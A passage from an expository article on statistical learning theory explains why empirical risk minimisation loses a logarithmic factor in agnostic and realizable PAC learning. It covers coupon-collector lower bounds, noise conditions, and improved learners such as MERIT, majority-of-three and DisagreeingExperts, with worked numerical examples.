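A larger α makes each misplaced minus sign more expensive, but it also makes the light points easier to find. They stay hidden as long as the difference in means, αn/u, is at most comparable to √((n/u) log(u/d)). The largest suitable α is therefore of order √(u log(u/d)/n). At least d/2 misplaced signs then add at least

(d/2)(α/u), which is of order d√(log(u/d)/(un)).

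Substituting u = d/τ turns this into √(τd log(1/τ)/n), as in the theorem.

The same substitution gives α of order √(d log(1/τ)/(τn)). Since a probability can't be negative, α can't exceed 1, which is why the theorem requires τ to be at least of order d log(n/d)/n.

The constants in the proof are extremely loose. The ordinary counts have to fall more than eight standard deviations below their mean, but the proof guarantees a shortfall of only √log(2u/d)/6 standard deviations. This exceeds eight only when u/d is above about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the proof as written covers only τ below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. However, a direct calculation shows that the effect already appears at realistic sizes.

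### An example with 1,000 points

Let u = 1,000, d = 10, n = 100,000 and α = 0.2, which is close to √(u log(u/d)/n) ≈ 0.215. Each of the ten light points has probability 0.0008, so τ = 0.008. Each of the other 990 points has probability 0.992/990 ≈ 0.001002. An ordinary point appears 100.2 times on average (standard deviation 10.0), and a light point appears 80 times (standard deviation 8.9).

The means are about two standard deviations apart, yet most of the lowest counts belong to ordinary points. By a normal approximation, about 6.9 of the 990 ordinary points and 3.1 of the ten light points have counts below 75.6. These are the ten lowest counts, so ERM puts only about three of its ten minus signs on light points. Each of the other 6.9 adds 0.001002 − 0.0008 = 0.000202 to the excess error. The total excess is about 0.0014, so ERM errs on 0.94% of new examples, compared with 0.8% for the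 best rule.

Other values of α give a smaller excess, either because the light points are easier to find or because missing them matters less.

| α | Best error τ | Average count of a light point | Light points among the ten lowest counts | ERM's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 90 | 0.8 | 0.0009 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 80 | 3.1 | 0.0014 |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 70 | 6.5 | 0.0011 |
| 0.4 | 0.006 | 60 | 8.9 | 0.0004 |

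If α stays at 0.2, ERM finds nearly nine of the light points with 400,000 examples, and its excess error falls to about 0.0003. But the hard distribution can change with n. If α is 0.1 at the same sample size, ERM again finds only about three light points, and its excess error is about 0.0007. Four times the data has halved the original excess error, as a rate of 1/√n implies.

To see how the loss grows as τ shrinks, we can repeat the calculation for smaller τ, using the worst α each time and enough data for every point to appear many times. ERM's excess error is then about 1.4 times √(τd/n) at τ = 0.01, 2.3 times at τ = 0.0001 and 3.2 times at τ = 0.000001. Over the same range, √log(1/τ) rises from 2.1 to 3.7.

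### The rule that H lacks

The rule that assigns +1 everywhere would make no mistakes here, but it is not in H. Adding it would leave the VC dimension at d and make the example with 1,000 points trivial. The sample almost certainly includes every point, so every other rule would make mistakes on it, and ERM would return the perfect one. The sample contains all the information a learner needs, and the loss comes from requiring the learner to output a rule in H.

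Improper learners can avoid the loss on every class, since the one that Mathiasen and colleagues constructed has neither of ERM's logarithmic factors.

The example suggests that a proper learner might do well whenever H contains the best of all possible rules. This is true in one important setting. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) studied problems where H contains the best possible rule and labels are rarely close to coin flips. They constructed a proper learner whose excess error has the optimal order, with no extra logarithm. They call this perhaps surprising, because H also contains a perfect rule in the realizable setting, yet proper learners can still lose a logarithmic factor there.

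### When the best rule makes no mistakes

At τ = 0 the loss comes from points that the sample misses. Suppose 1,000 points are equally likely. A sample of 1,000 examples contains many repeats and misses over a third of the points. Once only one point is missing, it takes another 1,000 draws on average to appear. The one before it takes 500, and so on back to the first. Seeing all the points takes

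1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000)

draws on average, or about 7,500. This is the coupon collector's problem, and the sum in brackets grows like the logarithm of the number of points.

To see how this affects ERM, let H contain every rule that assigns −1 to at most d of k points. The VC dimension is still d, but H now includes the rule that assigns +1 everywhere. Suppose that the points are equally likely and every true label is +1. A sample of n examples misses each point with probability about e^(−n/k), so about k e^(−n/k) points are missing. This number is still d when n = k log(k/d). ERM may then return the rule that assigns −1 to d missing points. That rule makes no mistakes on the sample but has a true error of d/k. Solving for k gives about n/log(n/d), so the error is of order

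d log(n/d)/n.

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and k = 15,000, the sample misses about 19 points on average and almost always at least ten. ERM's error can therefore be 10/15,000, or 0.00067, nearly seven times d/n.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, credit Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Auer and Ortner (2007), among others, with proving that any bound valid for every version of ERM must include this logarithmic factor.

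In this example, a better way of breaking ties solves the problem. A learner that assigns −1 only to points it has seen with that label also minimises the sample error, and here it returns the perfect rule. To make every proper learner fail, we have to remove that rule from H again.

Let H contain only the rules that assign −1 to exactly d points, and set α = 1 in the earlier construction. The light points then have probability zero, and the rule that assigns −1 to them never errs, so τ = 0. A proper learner has to distinguish points that can't occur from points that haven't occurred yet, but it can't do so from the sample.

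With 15,000 ordinary points, ten points of probability zero and 100,000 examples, about 29 points are missing from the sample. The learner must assign −1 to ten points, and it does best by choosing ten of the missing ones. On average, about 6.6 of the ten chosen points are ordinary, which gives an error of 0.00044. This is lower than the worst ERM's error of 0.00067 in the previous example, but no choice of tie-breaking can reduce it further.

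In general, the learner can't do well while at least d ordinary points are missing. It then chooses d points from at least 2d that look alike, and on average at least half of its choices are ordinary. Bousquet and colleagues bound the number of examples this requires with a version of the coupon collector's problem in which the collector may stop with m of the k points missing. The average number of draws is

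k(1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 2) + … + 1/k),

and the variance is at most k²/m. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that a collector who succeeds with probability at least 1/2 needs at least

k(log(k/m) − 1 − √(2/m))

draws. With m close to d and k of order d/ε, this is of order (d/ε) log(1/ε).

Their theorem states that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d on which every proper learner needs on the order of

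(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, for all ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/100. The class contains separate groups of points of every size, and each rule treats one group in the way just described and gives all other points the same label. An adversary can therefore choose a group of the right size for any ε, so one class is hard at every accuracy. In the theorem for τ > 0, by contrast, the class depends on n and τ. Bousquet and colleagues describe the result as essentially folklore. Several people had found it independently by adapting an argument that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz published in 2014 for problems with many labels.

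The restriction δ < 1/100 comes from the proof, which shows only that the learner fails with probability at least 1/68. The running value δ = 0.05 is outside that range, but the loss in the example with 15,000 points is not rare. For any fixed way of choosing among the missing points, the learner nearly always puts several of its ten minus signs on ordinary points.

The VC dimension d alone doesn't determine whether a class causes this loss. In *Localization of VC Classes*, Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016) observe that d describes ERM's worst-case rate when labels are arbitrary, but is not enough when the labels have little or no noise. Thresholds on a line and the rules that assign −1 to at most one point both have VC dimension 1. When τ = 0, ERM over thresholds can err only in the gap between the last −1 and the first +1 in the sample, whose average probability is at most about 2/n. For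 the other class, ERM's error can be of order log(n)/n.

The lower bounds for zero and positive τ agree where their ranges meet. When τ is about d log(n/d)/n, √(τd log(1/τ)/n) is also of order d log(n/d)/n. In the running case, the ranges meet near τ = 0.0009, where the square root is 0.0008 and d log(n/d)/n is 0.0009. Below that τ, a more accurate best rule helps a proper learner little on the hardest classes.

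## On which problems does ERM avoid the loss?

The lower bound for proper learners depends on a particular class and an unfavourable distribution. On many other problems ERM attains the best possible order, and it always does when the rules are thresholds. Whether it attains this order depends on how many clearly different rules have nearly the smallest error.

### Only disagreements with the best rule count

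ERM picks a rule h over the best rule h* only if h makes no more mistakes on the sample. Examples where the two rules agree don't affect this comparison, because both rules are right or both are wrong. If h and h* disagree with probability p, the difference between their sample errors varies by about √(p/n) by chance. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so p is at most the sum of their errors, er(h) + τ, which is about 2τ for a near-best rule. A single such rule can therefore raise ERM's error by about √(τ/n). A logarithm appears in this excess error when many rules each have a nearly independent chance of making fewer mistakes than h* on the sample.

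Two classes of VC dimension 1 show the difference. The first contains the rules that assign −1 to exactly one of 1/τ equally likely points, and every true label is +1. Any two of these rules disagree with probability 2τ, so a cover of radius τ in disagreement probability must include all of them, which means 100 rules for τ = 0.01 and 10,000 for τ = 0.0001. The second class is the thresholds on a line, where five rules are enough to come within τ of every threshold that is within 2τ of h*, whatever τ is.

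### Why thresholds are safe

Mathiasen and colleagues use this observation to derive a guarantee for ERM. In their setting, x can be anything, as long as a score fixed in advance maps each x to a number between −1 and 1. A rule assigns +1 to every x whose score reaches some cut-off.

Let a* be the cut-off of h*. A rule with a lower cut-off a disagrees with h* exactly where the score is at least a but below a*. Lowering a only adds points to this set, so the disagreement sets for lower cut-offs are nested. The sets for higher cut-offs are also nested, and none of them overlaps a set for a lower cut-off.

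Some thresholds disagree with h* with probability at most s. On each side of h*, the regions where they disagree with it are nested, so the union of those regions also has probability at most s. All the disagreements of these thresholds with h* therefore lie in a region of probability at most 2s.

Let q be the fraction of the sample in that region. Give each threshold a coordinate equal to the fraction of the sample on which it disagrees with h*, with a plus sign for lower cut-offs and a minus sign for higher ones. Two thresholds then disagree on a fraction of the sample equal to the difference between their coordinates, and all the coordinates lie in an interval of length at most q. Since the distance between two rules is the square root of their disagreement, a cover at distance u needs at most 1 + q/u² rules. Chaining bounds the average largest random sum by

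(12/√n) ∫₀^√q √(log(1 + q/u²)) du = 12 √(q/n) ∫₀¹ √(log(1 + 1/v²)) dv,

where the second form comes from substituting u = v√q. The last integral is a fixed number below 1.65.

For a general class, Haussler's packing bound puts log(2e/u) under the square root, and integrating only up to √q leaves a factor of log(1/q). For thresholds, the rules near h* have the same structure at every scale, so the size of the cover depends only on the ratio q/u² and the integral has no logarithmic factor.

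Since q is at most 2s on average, the bound becomes 28√(s/n). ERM's rule disagrees with h* with probability at most 2τ + E, where E is its excess error. Leaving out the confidence terms, this gives

E ≤ C√((2τ + E)/n),

and solving for E gives an excess error of order √(τ/n) + 1/n. The full lemma states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess error ≤ 223,000 (√(τ log(12/δ)/n) + log(12/δ)/n).

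With that constant, the bound is far above 1 at n = 100,000. But it has the same order as the general lower bound for d = 1, so ERM is optimal up to constants on thresholds at every τ.

### Measuring complexity near the best rule

The argument extends to other classes by using the size of the region where near-best rules differ from h*. For the set of rules that disagree with h* with probability at most s, let θ be the probability of the region where at least one of them disagrees with h*, divided by s. For thresholds, θ is at most 2.

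Sample points outside the region add nothing to any comparison with h*, so a proof can discard them and apply Haussler's bound to the rest. Among the remaining points, a rule disagrees with h* on a fraction of about 1/θ instead of s. The logarithm of 1/s becomes a logarithm of θ, and ERM's square-root term is of order

√(τ(d(1 + log θ) + log(1/δ))/n).

In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke and colleagues use an inequality of this form, with the logarithm of a region's probability divided by the probability of disagreement inside it.

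Consider the rules that assign −1 to exactly 10 of 1,000 points. At every point, some rule within 2% of h* disagrees with h*, so the region of disagreement is the whole space. This makes θ equal to 1/0.02 = 50 and log θ about 3.9. As τ falls, θ grows like 1/τ, and the full logarithmic factor returns.

This ratio can still overstate the difficulty. Suppose the points form d separate blocks and each rule uses its own threshold in every block. A rule within s of h* can differ from it by as much as s in any one block, so the region where such rules can disagree with h* has probability up to 2ds, and log θ can be as large as log(2d). Yet at most 5^d rules within s of h* can all be more than s/2 apart from each other, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to d, without the extra factor of log θ.

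Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke accordingly count well-separated rules near h* instead of measuring the region. In *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes*, Giné and Koltchinskii consider more general functions than classification rules. They bound ratios such as a rule's gap divided by a function of its size, and express the conditions through the average of the largest gap among small functions. They extend results that Alexander proved for VC classes in the late 1980s.

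### When near-best rules almost coincide

ERM can also avoid the loss when its serious competitors are nearly the same rule as h*. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke and colleagues prove a lemma for this case, which they need in the analysis of an improper learner. Suppose that every rule in H disagrees with h* with probability at most p. For any h,

er(h) − er(h*) = Pr[h errs and h* does not] − Pr[h* errs and h does not],

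and the same identity holds for sample errors. The sample therefore compares h with h* accurately if it estimates both probabilities on the right accurately.

Each of the two events lies inside the disagreement set, so its probability is at most p. As h ranges over H, the events form two families of sets with VC dimension of order d. The first-order uniform bound applies to these sets as if they were the mistakes of rules with true error at most p. Since ERM's rule has no more sample errors than h*, its excess error is at most of order

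√(p(d log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/n) + (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.

The first term still contains log(1/p), but a small p can offset it. If p = τ/log(1/τ), then log(1/p) is at most 2 log(1/τ), so p log(1/p) is at most 2τ. The first term is then of order √(τ(d + log(1/δ))/n), as in the lower bound. The log(n/d) in the second term remains.

The condition on p only has to hold for rules whose error is close to that of h*, because the first-order theorem already rules out ERM returning a much worse rule. This still requires a fairly large sample. At τ = 0.01, the permitted disagreement with h* is 0.0022. With constants set to 1 and the terms in δ left out, ERM's guarantee at n = 100,000 allows an excess error of 0.0031, and a rule with that excess error must disagree with h* at least that often, which is above the limit.

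With a million examples, the allowed excess is 0.0008 and the condition can hold. When it does, the square-root term falls from 0.0007 to 0.0004, which is close to √(τd/n), at 0.0003.

The hard class violates the condition because its near-best rules can place their minus signs on entirely different points, so they disagree with probability about 2τ. Thresholds can also violate it if the labels are nearly coin flips over a stretch of probability 2τ, but ERM still avoids the loss there because the disagreement sets are nested.

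### Massart and Tsybakov noise

Under some assumptions about the labels, near-best rules must be close to h*. Let η(x) be the probability that x has the label +1. The Bayes rule, which is the best of all possible rules, predicts the more likely label at every x. Under the two standard noise conditions, H contains this rule, so h* is the Bayes rule. If another rule disagrees with h* at x, its probability of error at x is higher by |2η(x) − 1|.

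Massart's condition keeps every label away from a coin flip. For some γ > 0,

|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every x.

Each disagreement then costs at least 2γ, so a rule with excess error E disagrees with h* with probability at most E/(2γ). Using this as p in the previous bound gives an inequality of the form

E ≤ C√(E d log(n/d)/(γn)),

and hence an excess error of order d log(n/d)/(γn).

Suppose each label is wrong with probability 1%. Then τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.49, and with constants set to 1 the expression d log(n/d)/(2γn) is 0.0009 in the running case. The first-order theorem gives 0.0031 for the same τ because it also covers noise concentrated on a few points with almost random labels. Massart's condition does not remove the logarithm in general. When γ = 1/2, the labels have no noise, and in this realizable setting every proper learner still incurs the logarithmic factor on some classes.

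Tsybakov's condition permits labels close to a coin flip if they are rare. For some α between 0 and 1 and some constant a′,

Pr[|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t] ≤ a′ t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0.

A larger α means fewer very noisy points. For example, if x is uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x, the probability on the left is 2t for t up to 1/2, so α = 1/2. The Bayes rule is the threshold at 1/2. A threshold at 1/2 + z differs from it with probability z, but its excess error is only z² because the labels near 1/2 are very noisy.

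In general, Tsybakov's condition makes p at most aE^α for a constant a. Substituting this for p gives an E^(2−α) of order (d/n) log(n/d), so ERM's excess error is at most of order

((d/n) log(n/d))^(1/(2−α)).

Massart and Nédélec proved this rate in 2006. As α goes from 0 to 1, the exponent of 1/n rises from 1/2 to 1.

With constants set to 1, ERM's bound in the running case is 0.0037 at α = 3/4 and would be 0.0006 without the logarithm. At α = 1/2, the bound is 0.0095 and would be 0.0022 without the logarithm. The worst-case rate with no noise condition is 0.01, so at α = 1/2 the logarithm cancels nearly all the benefit of the condition.

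### A proper learner that removes the logarithm

The best lower bound under Tsybakov noise has no logarithm, and for twenty years nobody knew whether a learner could match it. The proper learner that Hanneke and colleagues published in August 2026, under the name MERIT, has an excess error of order

((d + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α)),

which settles the question. MERIT uses ERM repeatedly while dividing the possible values of x into regions of increasing noise. Each round has three steps:

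1. On fresh examples from the current region, keep the rules whose sample error is close to the lowest.
2. Look for two of these rules that disagree on a substantial part of the region. Set aside the points on which they disagree for the next round, and repeat until no such pair is left.
3. On the remaining points, where the surviving rules now nearly agree, run ERM and keep only the rules that do almost as well as its choice.

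The second step finds noisy points without estimating η(x). Disagreeing with the Bayes rule adds the most error where labels are clear, so two near-best rules can differ widely only where labels are nearly coin flips. Tsybakov's condition limits the probability of such points, so the regions shrink from round to round. The logarithm in ERM's bound shrinks with them, since it depends on a region's probability divided by the probability of disagreement inside it.

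MERIT needs ⌈log₂ log₂(n/d)⌉ + 1 rounds, or five in the running case. The rounds' contributions sum to at most a constant multiple of the optimal rate. On the last region, the proof uses the ordinary worst-case rate, scaled down by the region's small probability.

The final output is any rule in H that passes the tests in every region. Such a rule exists with high probability, because the Bayes rule belongs to H and is best in each region separately.

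MERIT takes a and α as inputs, and its constants depend on them. Its proof also requires about 10²⁷ examples for α = 1/2 and the running values of d and δ, even with the leading constant set to 1. The result does not show that ERM is worse than MERIT on any given class, because the logarithm in ERM's rate comes from an upper bound.

MERIT cannot achieve this in the first-order setting, where H may not contain the Bayes rule. In the hard class, two near-best rules disagree at points with unambiguous labels because each wrongly assigns minus signs to different points. The best rule overall also need not be near-best in every region, since all its mistakes may fall in one region where another rule makes none. Combining the best choices from separate regions can then require a rule outside H, and the lower bound for proper learners shows that no other way of selecting a rule from H solves the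 problem.

MERIT does not help in the realizable setting either. As α approaches 1, it reduces to a single run of ERM on the whole space, so its error bound still has the usual logarithmic factor.

### Remembering labels that never vary

ERM can still incur the loss when each x has a fixed label, since every true label in the hard class is +1. But fixed labels allow a simple improvement. The learner of Ben-David and colleagues combines ERM with memorising by replacing the chosen rule's prediction at every sampled x with the label observed there. The resulting rule usually lies outside H, so the learner is improper.

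Their proof for a class of two rules shows how memorising helps. If one rule is clearly better where the two differ, ERM picks it. If the difference is small, ERM may pick the worse rule, but the memorised labels then correct enough of its mistakes to make up for the difference. For two rules that differ on at most K points, the learner needs at most

8(K^(1/3) log(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2 log(4/δ))/ε

examples. With K = 20, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, this is about 128,000. With noisy labels, even choosing between two rules at a single point can take about 2.7 million examples.

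For a general class of diameter K, the sample complexity is at most of order

(K^(1/3) d^(2/3) + K^(1/3) log(1/δ)^(2/3) + log(1/δ))/ε,

up to powers of logarithms. The diameter counts the points on which two rules can differ, whatever their probabilities.

This makes the bound very favourable for the class of rules that assign −1 to exactly d points. Two such rules differ on at most 2d points, however many points there are. With K = 2d, the bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, the same as in the realizable setting apart from the hidden logarithms. It holds for every fixed labelling, whatever τ is. For ε = 0.001 the expression is 13,000, whereas the first-order lower bound, which allows noisy labels and other classes, corresponds to 143,000 examples at τ = 0.01. Memorising removes the term in 1/ε², but because the bound hides logarithms, it does not settle whether memorising also removes ERM's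 last logarithmic factor.

In the example with 1,000 points, a sample of 100,000 almost certainly contains every point, so a learner that memorises the sample makes no mistakes. Its ERM rule, however, errs on nearly 1% of new examples.

### One distribution and a growing sample

The worst-case theorems let the bad distribution depend on n, but a practitioner usually faces one distribution and collects more data from it. Hanneke and Xu studied how fast ERM's average excess error falls in that situation. They found three possible rates for τ > 0 in classes with at least three rules, and had found four for τ = 0 in an earlier paper.

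| Class | Example | ERM's rate for τ = 0 | ERM's rate for τ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Rules with −1 on exactly 10 of 1,000 points | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | Thresholds on the natural numbers | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | Rules with +1 on a single natural number | log(n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Infinite VC dimension | Open subsets of an interval | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

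An entry R(n) such as e^(−n) means that the average excess error is at most C R(cn), where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. The entry o(n^(−1/2)) means that the excess error falls faster than 1/√n, though only barely on some distributions.

A finite class has an exponential rate because every rule worse than h* has an error that is higher by at least some fixed g > 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given worse rule matches or beats h* on the sample with probability at most exp(−ng²/2). By the union bound over the N rules in the class, the probability that any worse rule does so is at most N exp(−ng²/2), where N does not grow with n.

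In an infinite class, the gap g between the lowest error τ and the errors of other rules can be zero. But if the VC dimension d is finite, rules whose error approaches τ disagree less and less with the best rules, or with a limit of rules if none attains τ. The disagreement p in the bound √(pd log(1/p)/n) therefore tends to zero as n grows, and the bound shrinks faster than 1/√n.

The hard class is finite for any given n and τ, so ERM's error on each of its distributions eventually falls exponentially. In the example with 1,000 points and light points that are 20% less likely than average, a normal approximation puts the excess error at no more than about 0.000002 for a million examples. But at that sample size, ERM's excess error is about 0.0004 on another distribution, whose light points are only about 6% less likely than average. Because some distribution in this sequence is still hard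 at each n, the worst-case rate can be slow even though ERM eventually has a fast rate on every one of them. The rate alone isn't enough to determine how many examples a given distribution needs before the fast decline begins.

At τ = 0, the entry log(n)/n shows that the logarithmic factor remains even for some individual distributions. For τ > 0, the table gives the two infinite classes of finite VC dimension the same rate, o(n^(−1/2)), which is too coarse to show a logarithmic difference between them.

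ERM can also do worse than other learners by this measure, and by far more than a logarithm. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) determines the best rates that any learner can achieve for every distribution. Some infinite classes allow the almost exponential rate e^(−o(n)), namely those without an infinite Littlestone tree. This is a binary tree of points in which, for every finite path from the root, some rule in H gives exactly the labels along that path.

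Thresholds on the natural numbers have no such tree. Once a threshold assigns +1 to a point m, it has only finitely many possible positions, too few to produce all the labellings further down the tree. ERM has the optimal worst-case order on these thresholds at every τ. Yet on some distributions its excess error falls only slightly faster than 1/√n, while the best learner's falls almost exponentially.

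## Can combinations of ERM classifiers close the gap?

When τ = 0, a majority vote over a few ERM rules, each learned from part of the sample, has error of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, which removes ERM's extra factor of log(n/d). A plain vote can fail badly when even the best rule makes mistakes (τ > 0), but two combinations from 2024 and 2025, designed more carefully, come close to the optimal order in that case.

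### Voting when the best rule makes no mistakes

Hanneke's optimal learner for the realizable setting, from *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), builds on a voting method by Simon. It runs ERM on many overlapping sub-samples and takes a majority vote. The number of sub-samples grows like n^0.79, so 100,000 examples need about 9,000 runs of ERM. Larsen showed in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that bagging, a heuristic Breiman introduced in 1996 that uses random sub-samples, is also optimal. According to *Majority-of-Three* (2024), on the order of log(n/δ) sub-samples are enough, and log(n/δ) is 14.5 in the running case.

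*Majority-of-Three* studied an even simpler learner, which splits the sample into three equal blocks, runs ERM on each and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The vote is wrong at x only if at least two of the three classifiers are wrong there. Because the classifiers are trained on independent blocks, their mistakes need not overlap much, even when each makes many.

In the earlier class of rules that assign −1 to at most ten of 15,000 points, ERM's error can be 0.00067, because all ten minus signs may fall on points absent from the sample. If we split the sample into three blocks, and ERM always assigns −1 to the first ten points missing from each block in some fixed order, each of the three rules still errs on ten points. But each block contains about 89% of the points, so a point missing from one block usually appears in the other two. On average, at least two rules err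 together on only about 2.5 points, so their majority vote has an average error of 0.00017, a quarter of ERM's.

*Majority-of-Three* proved that the vote's average error is of optimal order, but its high-probability bound had an extra doubly logarithmic factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) removed that factor in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proving that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's error is at most 10⁷(d + log(1/δ))/n.

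The argument is easiest to follow for the average error. Let m = n/3 be the size of a block, and let r(x) be the probability, over the draw of a block, that ERM's rule errs at x. The average error of one rule is the average of r(x) over x. Two independent rules both err at x with probability r(x)², so the average probability that they err together is the average of r(x)².

Let G be the set of points where r(x) exceeds some level a. On average, ERM errs on more than a fraction a of G, even though its rule fits every example in the block that falls in G. ERM's realizable guarantee, applied inside G, makes this impossible if the block has many examples there, so G must have a small probability:

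Pr[r(x) > a] ≤ (160/(am)) (d log(e/a) + 1).

The average of r(x)² is the integral of 2a Pr[r(x) > a] over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound, which leaves

(320/m) ∫₀¹ (d log(e/a) + 1) da = 320(2d + 1)/m.

This has order d/n, with no logarithm. The same calculation for the average of r(x), the error of a single rule, has no factor a to cancel the 1/a, so logarithms of the sample size appear. For the high-probability bound, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy consider several test points at once to control higher powers of the overlap, up to a power of about log(1/δ).

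GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, helped shorten this proof. Rawal had already found a longer one when the two authors began using the model to check calculations and look for simplifications. They then gave it the problem with a few hints from the existing proof and ran it repeatedly, and one run led to the shorter argument they published. In an informal test where the models were given only the problem statement, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof.

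### Why a plain vote fails when τ is positive

When a majority vote is wrong, at least half of the rules are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the average error of the rules. If each rule has error τ + E, the vote's error is at most 2τ + 2E. At τ = 0 the doubling affects only the constant, but at τ = 0.01 the bound allows an excess error of 0.01 even if E is zero. The best possible rate in the running case is about 0.001.

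The loss can occur, as in the following example. Three rare points each have probability 0.005, a fourth point has the remaining probability, and every true label is +1. H has three rules, each of which assigns −1 to a different pair of rare points and +1 everywhere else. Each rule has error 0.01, so ERM has no excess error whichever one it returns. But a majority vote over all three has error 0.015, because two of the rules are wrong at every rare point.

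On each block, ERM returns the rule that is right at the rare point with the most examples. By symmetry, each rule is equally likely, apart from ties. At any sample size, the three blocks therefore give three different rules with probability 2/9, and the vote then has an excess error of 0.005. Bagging can fail in the same way. If the rare points appear about equally often in the sample, ERM returns each rule on fewer than half of the sub-samples, and the vote is wrong at all three points. With 2k + 1 rare points and 2k + 1 rules, each wrong at k + 1 points, an equal vote can have an error close to 2τ for large k.

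One remedy is to change the threshold of the vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) studies a related problem in which an adversary may alter an example before the learner classifies it. Its agnostic learner uses the share of votes as a score and learns the threshold from data, because a fixed majority threshold is "too crude". In the example above, +1 gets one of the three votes on each rare point and all three on the fourth point, so a threshold of one quarter would classify every point correctly.

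### Finding an easier problem where two rules agree

In 2024, Hanneke and colleagues introduced DisagreeingExperts, the first learner proved to beat ERM's guarantee in the agnostic setting. It divides the possible values of x into two regions and uses a separate ERM rule in each, rather than taking a vote.

The "experts" are the near-best rules that ERM might plausibly return. If we leave out δ and the smaller term, their excess error is of order √(τd log(1/τ)/n). If every pair of them disagrees with probability at most about τ/log(1/τ), then ERM already avoids the extra logarithm in this term, by the earlier bound for near-best rules that almost coincide. Otherwise, some pair h₁ and h₂ disagrees more often, and the algorithm can use that pair to find an easier problem.

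There are only two labels, so exactly one of the two rules is wrong wherever they disagree. Wherever they agree, both are wrong or both are right. Adding their errors therefore counts each disagreement once and each shared mistake twice:

er(h₁) + er(h₂) = Pr[h₁ and h₂ disagree] + 2 Pr[both are wrong].

Suppose both rules have error τ = 0.01 and disagree with probability τ/log(1/τ), which is 0.0022. They are then both wrong with probability (0.02 − 0.0022)/2 = 0.0089. The region where they agree has probability 0.9978, so their error on it is 0.0089/0.9978, which still rounds to 0.0089. The best error on this region is therefore at most 0.0089, compared with 0.01 on the whole space.

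The division never matters much, because near-best rules disagree with probability at most about 2τ. A larger concern is that h₁ and h₂ may have errors somewhat above τ. If their excess errors are as large as half the disagreement probability, the calculation shows no improvement. At n = 100,000, ERM's guarantee with constants set to 1 allows an excess error of 0.0031, while half the disagreement probability is 0.0011, so the argument needs a larger sample.

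### Repeating the step

The algorithm can now look for another pair of near-best rules that disagree within the region where h₁ and h₂ agree. Each such pair multiplies the best error on the remaining region by at most about 1 − 1/(2 log(1/τ)). After t rounds the best error is at most about

τ exp(−t/(2 log(1/τ))).

This reaches τ/log(1/τ) after t = 2 log(1/τ) log log(1/τ) rounds, or about 14 rounds at τ = 0.01. The proof guarantees less progress per round and has a constant of 32 instead of 2, which gives about 225 rounds.

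A best error of τ/log(1/τ) is low enough to cancel the logarithmic factor in ERM's bound, so the square-root term on the remaining region is of order √(τd/n). The calculation is the same as for near-best rules that almost coincide.

The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the sample into three parts. Run ERM on one part and use its sample error as an estimate of τ.
2. Take half of the next part and divide it into t batches, one for each round. In each round, discard the examples on which an earlier pair disagrees. Among the rules that do nearly best on the rest, look for a pair that disagrees on at least a fraction γ/log(1/γ) of them, where γ is the lowest sample error. Stop early if there is no such pair or if γ is already very small.
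3. Divide the other half of this part according to whether any of the pairs disagrees at x. Run ERM separately on the two groups of examples.
4. Classify a new x with the ERM rule from the disagreement group if some pair disagrees at x, and with the other ERM rule if every pair agrees.
5. Run ordinary ERM on the same part of the sample as well. Return whichever of the two classifiers makes fewer mistakes on the part not yet used.

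For example, let H be the class of rules that assign −1 to exactly 10 of 1,000 equally likely points, and let every true label be +1. Suppose the algorithm finds two rules that have no −1 points in common. They disagree on 20 points and are both right on the other 980. If the samples used for the final ERM runs include every point, ERM on the 980 points returns a rule whose −1 points all lie among the 20, and ERM on the 20 points returns a rule whose −1 points all lie among the 980. Using each of these rules on the points it was trained on gives a classifier that assigns +1 everywhere and makes no mistakes, whereas every rule in H makes 10.

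### Why the two ERM runs are enough

Let P be the probability that a new x falls in the region where at least one pair disagrees. This region must not become too large as the algorithm adds pairs. By the identity above, a pair that disagrees with probability p lowers the best error on the remaining region by about p/2. The total reduction can't exceed τ, so P is at most about 2τ. The proof uses looser constants and gives P ≤ 8τ.

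About Pn examples fall in the disagreement region. The labels there may be close to coin flips, and the proof uses only ERM's worst-case rate, √(d/(Pn)). This is a large excess error, but it affects only a fraction P of new examples, so it contributes

P √(d/(Pn)) = √(Pd/n) ≤ √(8τd/n).

If P = 0.02, about 2,000 of the 100,000 examples fall in the region. With constants set to 1, ERM's excess error inside the region is 0.07, which adds 0.0014 to the overall error.

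Now compare the combined classifier with h*. Write er_≠ for error within the disagreement region and er_= for error on the rest. Then

τ = P er_≠(h*) + (1 − P) er_=(h*).

In each region, the best rule in H does at least as well as h*, and ERM's excess error over that rule contributes at most order √(τd/n) to the total. Adding the two regions therefore gives an error of at most

τ + C√(τd/n).

The coefficient of τ is one because the regions don't overlap, so the sum counts each mistake of h* only once. A bound based on voting doesn't use such a division into non-overlapping regions.

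### The limits of DisagreeingExperts

With the terms left out above, the guarantee for DisagreeingExperts is

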